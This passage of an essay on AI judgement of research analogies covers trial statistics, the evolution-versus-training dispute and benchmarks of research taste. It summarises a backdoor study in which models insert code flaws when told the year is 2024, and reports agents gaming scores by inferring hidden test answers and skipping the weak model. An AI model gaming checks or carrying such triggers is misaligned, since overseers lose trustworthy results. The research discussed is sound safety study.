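At 100 hours per trial, the judge in the middle row would save about 4,300 hours per success. It would also reject 4 of the 20 productive analogies, and nobody would know which ones. These figures are only illustrative, because the true base rate for cross-domain analogies is unknown.

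When successes are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity. If the judge in the middle row recognised all 20 productive analogies, the number of trials per success would fall only from 7.1 to 5.9. If it instead kept its 80 percent sensitivity and rejected 99 percent of the unproductive ones, the number would fall to 1.6.

This judge would be right on about 85 percent of pairs if it broke ties at random. A weaker judge might be right on only 60 percent. If its scores for productive and unproductive analogies follow bell curves of equal width, its top 114 choices would contain about 4 productive analogies, or one in every 29 trials, compared with 2.3 in a random 114. Because even this modest improvement on chance would help, a test has to be large enough to detect it.

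### How many pairs a test needs

The number of independent pairs needed to distinguish an accuracy of p from the 50 percent expected by guessing is approximately

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power). For an accuracy of 60 percent (p = 0.6), the formula gives (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194 pairs. Detecting an accuracy of 70 percent would take 47 pairs, and detecting 55 percent would take about 780.

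The pairs must be independent. Comparing 20 productive analogies with ten failures each gives 200 pairs, but a judge that has memorised or misinterpreted one productive analogy may get all ten pairs containing it right or wrong together. If results for pairs that share a productive analogy have a correlation of 0.3, each set of ten provides as much information as 2.7 independent pairs. The test would then need about 720 pairs built from 72 productive analogies. Finding that many well-documented analogies, and failures to match them, would take a great deal of historical work.

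Small tests can mislead. Mao first compared systems on ten questions each, then repeated the comparison with up to 125, and had to revise two of the three original conclusions. In the small sample, for example, only one system's questions had led to an accepted result being overturned, but in the larger sample, questions from a simple rule based on citations had done so too.

### A prospective trial

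The strongest design is a prospective trial, in which researchers test new analogies after the judge has made its choices, so the results can't be in its training data. Mao has begun a less expensive version for research questions, freezing 200 in August 2026 to score against papers from 2027 to 2030. That version depends on other scientists happening to work on the questions, whereas a trial would test every chosen analogy directly.

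Artiles and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale. They put 40 ideas about language models through the same automated research process, which refined each idea, ran experiments and wrote a report. Ten ideas each came from their own scoring method, Claude, Gemini and random combinations. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports without being told where the ideas came from. On average, ideas from the scoring method ranked ahead of 63 percent of the field, the highest of the four groups, and random combinations ranked ahead of 30 percent, the lowest. In a separate check, GPT-5.5's judgements matched those of individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts' judgements matched each other's 58 percent of the time. Ten ideas per group is too few for firm conclusions. The ideas were also not cross-domain analogies, and a better report doesn't mean that its result has been confirmed.

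A trial of analogies could work as follows.

1. Researchers collect about 1,000 analogies for problems that laboratories are willing to work on, and discard those that fail a basic check of structure.
2. The judge ranks the rest. The researchers publish a digital fingerprint of the ranking, which would reveal any later change.
3. They take one group from the top of the ranking and draw another at random from the whole pool, with the same mix of target problems in both.
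4. Someone not involved in the selection puts every analogy into the same format and assigns it to a team with a fixed budget. The teams don't know which group it came from.
5. Before starting, each team records what result would count as success and which existing method it has to beat.
6. Assessors who know neither the group nor the ranking score every project, including those the teams abandoned.

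A third group of teams should receive the same problems without any analogy. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the analogy helped or a competent team would have solved the problem anyway.

The main obstacle is the amount of work required. If 2 percent of random analogies succeed and 14 percent of the judge's choices do, each group needs about 95 analogies for 80 percent power. At 100 hours per analogy, two groups would take 19,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person, and the group without analogies would add another 9,500 hours. If the judge only doubled the success rate from 2 to 4 percent, each group would need more than 1,100 analogies. Coding agents could make tests of this size feasible for computational problems, but not for those that need a wet laboratory or a telescope. Measuring how much each project improved on the existing method, instead of recording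 only success or failure, would also reduce the number of analogies needed.

Even with enough money, the trial could go wrong. Teams may turn a poor analogy into a different and better idea, so the assessors need to check whether the final work still uses the original mapping. Artiles and colleagues saw Claude's ideas drift in this way. Two of the ten were originally about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of the final reports were about it. A judge might also fill its list with versions of one promising analogy, which would then succeed or fail together. Allowing only one analogy for each combination of source and target problem would prevent the most obvious repetition.

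A fixed budget also favours analogies that produce results quickly, and the liquid drop model was slow to do so. Assessors could reassess every project after five years, but by then newer models would have replaced the model being tested. The items and results would still be a fair test of the newer models, provided nobody had published them.

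## Whether automated alignment research needs this judgement

Alignment researchers have to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet, so they often draw analogies to fields that have dealt with similar problems for longer. Some of these analogies have shaped research for years. How much automated researchers need to judge them depends on how much alignment work relies on analogies and how much of that work experiments can settle quickly.

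### What alignment research has borrowed

Principal–agent theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act in its interest without seeing everything the agent does. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield pair the principal with the AI's designer, the agent with the AI, and the contract with the reward the designer specifies. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will put less effort into whatever the tests leave out. One candidate inference is that a model trained hard on a measurable goal will likewise neglect what the measure omits.

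Experts disagree about how far this analogy holds. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that the theory gives no reason to expect cleverer agents to do their principals more harm. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 and concluded that it offers little evidence either way, because its models rarely include an agent far more capable than its principal. Employees also arrive with their own wants, which the theory takes as given, whereas training helps to create whatever an AI pursues. The inference about neglected tasks still holds despite this difference, but remedies that rely on paying the agent may not work for AI.

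Alignment researchers took the idea of a model organism from biology. Biologists study mice and fruit flies to learn about people, and alignment researchers train an AI model to misbehave in a particular way to study that fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The models still behaved this way after standard safety training.

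Common descent supports inferences from mice to people, because both inherited much of their physiology from the same ancestors. Even so, most drugs that enter human trials fail, usually after promising results in animals. A model organism in AI may share its design and training methods with the future system it represents. But researchers deliberately create its fault, and nobody knows whether a fault that developed on its own would respond to treatment in the same way.

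### The dispute over evolution

The most disputed analogy in the field compares training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, but it produced people, who mostly don't aim to spread theirs. They want food, sex, status and company, which used to go along with having surviving descendants. Contraception now lets them have sex without conceiving, and artificial sweeteners let them enjoy sweetness without the calories.

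*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that a process that optimises for one thing can produce a system that pursues another, and uses evolution as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) draws a stronger conclusion, that even training on an exact and simple objective doesn't make a system pursue that objective. The candidate inference is that an AI trained to be helpful may come to pursue things that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and will stop being helpful when the two no longer occur together.

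Proponents of the analogy between evolution and AI training point out that human evolution is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. They also argue that selection acts on what animals do, so it can't distinguish an animal that wants descendants from one that wants things that lead to descendants. Training that scores only a model's outputs has the same limitation. Nate Soares added in 2022 that human abilities carried over from the savannah to spaceflight, while the link between human desires and genetic fitness weakened. He expects AI systems' abilities to generalise further than their good behaviour in a similar way.

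Critics reply that this mapping pairs the wrong things. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that training an AI resembles the learning a brain does over a lifetime, because both directly adjust the connections that produce behaviour. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up the brain and its reward system before that learning begins.

| Human evolution | Counterpart in AI, for proponents | Counterpart in AI, for Pope |
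|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Developers' trial and error with designs |
| Genetic fitness | Training objective | What makes developers keep a design |
| The brain's rewards | None needed | Rewards given in training |
| Learning over a lifetime | None needed | Training |
| An adult's desires | The trained model's goals | The trained model's goals |

Under Pope's mapping, people love ice cream because the brain rewards sugar and fat and they learned to seek them, so this is not a case of training gone wrong. The lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want. Pope also explains the sudden growth of human abilities differently. For most of prehistory, nearly everything people learned died with them. Once they could pass on more than they lost, knowledge built up over many generations, which is a very short time for evolution. On this account, AI should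 not make the same jump, because developers already train language models on that accumulated knowledge.

A related objection is that the genome holds too little information to specify what an adult will think about. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the genome has no direct access to the concepts a brain learns. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it, whereas language models have concepts of honesty and helpfulness.

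Paul Christiano, also in 2022, thought that animal breeding was a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can watch what training produces and adjust it. He suggested that if careful breeders had selected people for friendliness, people would plausibly be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might still fail at abilities far beyond ours. Darwin had used breeding to explain natural selection, but Christiano's point was that natural selection, which no one directs, is a poor guide to a process that someone controls. Jacob Cannell went further in 2023, arguing that evolution had succeeded at what it selects for, since there are eight billion people.

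Defenders of the analogy have an answer to each objection. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have too few children on average to keep the population steady. A breeder also sees only behaviour, and a capable AI, unlike a sheep, might behave well because it knows it is being selected. A model can have the concept of honesty without being honest. The brain's reward for sugar worked well until the food supply changed, and developers may also fail to foresee what their own rewards will encourage. AI agents can also pass findings to one another between training runs, so a new kind of accumulation may still develop.

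The dispute is hard to settle because both mappings are consistent and link their parts causally, so a structural score would not decide between them. Under Bartha's test, the answer depends on which features of human evolution were essential to the result, and nobody can rerun evolution to find out. If the essential feature was that selection acts on behaviour and not directly on motives, AI training shares it, and the inference is a serious possibility. If it was that early humans had no concept of fitness, language models differ in the respect that matters.

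Experiments have confirmed a weak form of the inference. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had learned to pursue something that accompanied the goal in training, rather than the goal itself. But this was a simple system, and the result can be explained without reference to evolution.

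The evolution analogy probably counts as productive, because it helped start a lasting line of research into the goals that trained systems acquire. Researchers already knew that models can fail in new conditions, so they might soon have started this research without the analogy. The analogy could also be productive and still be a bad forecast of how advanced AI will turn out, just as the comparison of heat to a fluid was useful but false. People who know the arguments on both sides still disagree after years of debate, so an AI judge has no agreed verdict to learn from.

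### Errors that later work may not correct

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument that automated research needs good judgement of this kind. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe. Each round produces an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

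Some tasks in this plan, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria. Others don't, and on some of those human judgement is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues say this last group includes steering research, which means deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole body of work is broad enough. They don't discuss analogies separately, but choosing an analogy to build a research programme on is a decision of this kind.

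Their historical example is the ether, which most nineteenth-century physicists accepted. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and the delay put nobody in danger. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe could deploy it before anyone finds the error.

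An analogy can also mislead many studies at once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find a new agent safe but share an assumption about how such agents work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. Each study is certain to give a reassuring result if the agent is aligned, and has a 50 percent chance of giving one if it isn't. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results lower the chance of misalignment to about 1 in 1,000.

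Now suppose that all ten rely on one analogy, which has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong they will be reassuring whatever the agent is like. The chance of misalignment is then

(0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 0.17

or about 1 in 6. A hundred more studies of the same kind would hardly change this figure, because it depends almost entirely on whether the analogy holds.

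Automation could make such errors more common. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to favour the same analogies. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. And agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully.

This argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and the history of the evolution analogy counts somewhat against it. That analogy was influential, but critics examined it in great detail. However, people wrote those criticisms over several years, and an automated programme might go through several generations of agents in that time.

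Researchers can recognise that they need this judgement and still lack it. Bowkis and colleagues discuss breaking a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check, such as how relevant an experiment on a particular model organism is to the next agent. That question is almost purely about an analogy, and they expect experts to keep disagreeing about some questions like it.

### What cheap experiments can replace

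Where experiments are fast, agents can do well with little foresight. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

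If the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong one would score 80 percent when trained on correct answers, a method that reaches 75 percent recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 on the same task in five days, for about $18,000.

Much of this work borrowed nothing new from other fields. One method, which recovered 0.78, treated the weak model's answers as messages garbled by a noisy channel. That idea came from communication theory but has long been a standard tool in machine learning. Nobody had to judge the analogy again, because each training run took less than two hours. A good judge reduces the number of trials needed, but this saves little time when trials are so short.

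The agents did benefit from some direction. When each began with a different broad approach, the group improved faster and finished higher than when all nine chose for themselves. Without that direction, they soon crowded into a few approaches. Selecting specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed. Wen and colleagues therefore ask whether automated researchers need taste or just variety.

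People can supply that variety by proposing directions. The researchers in the study also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided how to score the results. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, therefore understates the human role when it describes proposing directions as the only meaningful part. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move to designing good evaluations.

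A larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, found no benefit from human direction. The researchers had agents reduce ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the truth). Each attempt took about half an hour of training. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

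That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was picked from about 150. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, where broad directions kept the agents working on different ideas. Here each run began from one specific idea, and every agent had read the same survey of earlier research.

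A score can replace judgement only if it measures the right thing. In the weak-to-strong study, agents discovered ways to score well that nobody had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it didn't need the weak model. Others worked out hidden test answers by submitting both options and seeing which raised the score. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they implemented the method poorly.

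The weak-to-strong problem is also an analogy, in which the small model represents humans and the larger one represents an AI more capable than they are. Both sides concern the supervision of AI, so the analogy isn't cross-domain, but someone still has to decide whether the results carry over. A score of 0.97 measures success on the stand-in problem and doesn't measure how well that problem represents the real one. The agents found their methods because the researchers knew the correct answers and could score every attempt. Nobody will have such answers for questions beyond human ability. The methods don't use the answers, so they may transfer, but nobody could repeat the search that found them.

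### Judging safety proposals

If people can't run an experiment to choose between research directions, an automated researcher has to compare proposals on paper. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models do this for AI safety. The test covers proposals in general and doesn't single out analogies. They built it in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, most of them derived from real proposals for a research fellowship.
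2. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig, Joren and Benton kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

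This left 92 pairs. The preferences in these pairs agreed with the scores of researchers from the other discussion 77 percent of the time, which serves as the estimate of expert accuracy. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Agreement was much lower before this filtering. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two who had not been in the same discussion, so people could not agree just because one had persuaded the other.

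| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53 to 68 percent therefore needed both the discussion and the filter. Discussion alone left overall agreement at about chance, but it made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. The 68 percent comes from only 65 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Requiring a two-point gap in scores raised agreement from 64 to 79 percent for proposals that answered different questions.

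Recordings of the discussions help explain why researchers disagreed. The most common reason, at 23 percent, was different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI would behave. Analogies with evolution or model organisms are supposed to help answer these questions. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and 17 percent from one researcher misreading the proposal.

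The 19 models did poorly. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, and the others scored between about 41 percent and just under 60 percent. Fable 5's result may be partly luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60 percent on average.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real ability. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on these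 pairs by 17 points.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Showing models examples of researchers' preferences helped only some of them, and their explanations suggest that they often used the examples to learn which techniques particular researchers liked.

The human standard has limits too. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. The labels record what a few researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The results cover models released up to August 2026, so they don't show whether newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, have improved.

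### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Models look much stronger in *TasteVal*, which asks them to make progress on a given problem. The eight problems come from AI development and include choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designs one experiment at a time. A separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI processor.

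For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the baseline. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on average, meaning it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. With only eight problems, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

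These successes did not depend on unusual analogies. A model sorted 540 of the AI systems' submissions by originality. Most either followed a known recipe or combined published methods, some changed a method's structure, and none had a component new to the literature. The strongest submissions also made no surprising use of ideas from other fields. The experts, too, mostly combined existing methods and invented no new components. *TasteVal* therefore shows how far a researcher can get without original ideas, but can't show whether models would recognise a good distant analogy.

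The two results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and a clear measure of progress, and lets it learn from each experiment before designing the next. A bad guess wastes only a few hours. *TASTE* has the model choose the better of two plans, with no results to learn from, and scores the choice against human opinion. A model could be excellent at improving a given measure but unable to judge which measure is worth improving.

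Opus 5 took both tests, so the difference probably doesn't come from testing different models. It scored near chance on *TASTE* but was about level with the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems, with an efficiency of 1.12. When the testers hid how they scored those four problems, its efficiency fell to 0.54. This drop fits the idea that models rely heavily on a clear measure of success, though it could be chance with so few problems, and the experts used for comparison had seen the scoring. A political science result also fits this idea. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

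### Judging arguments about an analogy

Whether evolution is a good guide to AI training is close to what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) calls a conceptual question. Nobody has access to the answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by examining arguments. Cooper and colleagues reason that judging an objection is easier than deciding who is right overall, so they collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and experts rated each one.

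The ratings separate how central an objection is from how strong it is. This distinction would help with the evolution dispute. Cannell's point about eight billion people is true, but it isn't very central to the claim that people want things other than genetic fitness. Pope's objection to the mapping is more central, because most of the other inferences depend on the mapping.

One mistake by Claude Opus 4 shows how surface similarity in an argument can mislead a model. The argument was meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique almost worthless, because the premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, since calling all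 her beliefs true endorses the moral ones. Claude gave the critique 0.9 out of 1, apparently because it noticed the word "ought" but missed its role in the premise.

Cooper and colleagues scored each judge on how it ordered pairs of critiques of the same text. When it put a pair in the wrong order, the penalty was the difference between the two critiques' human ratings. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested in 2025, had an average penalty of 0.080 per comparison, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Extra reasoning made little difference, perhaps because developers train it mostly on mathematics and code. The scores may overstate the models' judgement. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and long critiques written by the researchers were nearly always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style.

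Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques and combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. On the combined scale, where random guessing scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is about 91, Opus 5 scored 73.6. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. Since Opus 5 was near chance on *TASTE*, it may be better at weighing an objection that someone has already stated than at finding the weakness in a plan, though the two scales are not directly comparable. If so, an automated programme could have people or other models write objections to an analogy, then ask the judge which are central and strong.

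### Which alignment work depends on it

The need for this judgement depends on how soon a mistake would show up and how much harm it could do first.

| Alignment work | How a mistake would show up | Need to judge analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a fault that benchmarks measure well | In a trial lasting minutes or hours | Low |
| Designing a benchmark | Slowly, as models pass it and still misbehave | Moderate |
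| Choosing a research programme that will take years | After most of the money is gone | High |
| Applying results from model organisms or small models to future systems | Perhaps only once those systems exist | High |
| Deciding from many studies that a powerful system is safe | Possibly after deployment | Very high |

Only part of automated alignment research involves analogies between different fields. In long research programmes, researchers may have to judge whether evolution or economics is a sound guide. With model organisms, the borrowed idea is already established, and researchers mostly have to compare one AI system with another. An AI judge trained only on distant analogies might be little help with that comparison, even though both tasks involve similar questions about causes and differences.

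The work in the first row is also the easiest to automate. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify. As agents take over more of that work, decisions about relevance and direction will make up a larger share of people's work.

People can keep making those decisions for now, and developers can protect themselves from a bad analogy without knowing which analogies are bad. In the example of the ten reassuring studies, a judge who reduced the chance that the studies' shared analogy was wrong from 20 to 5 percent would cut the risk of misalignment from 17 percent to about 5 percent. Dividing the studies equally between two unrelated analogies, each with a 20 percent chance of being wrong, would cut the risk by the same amount.
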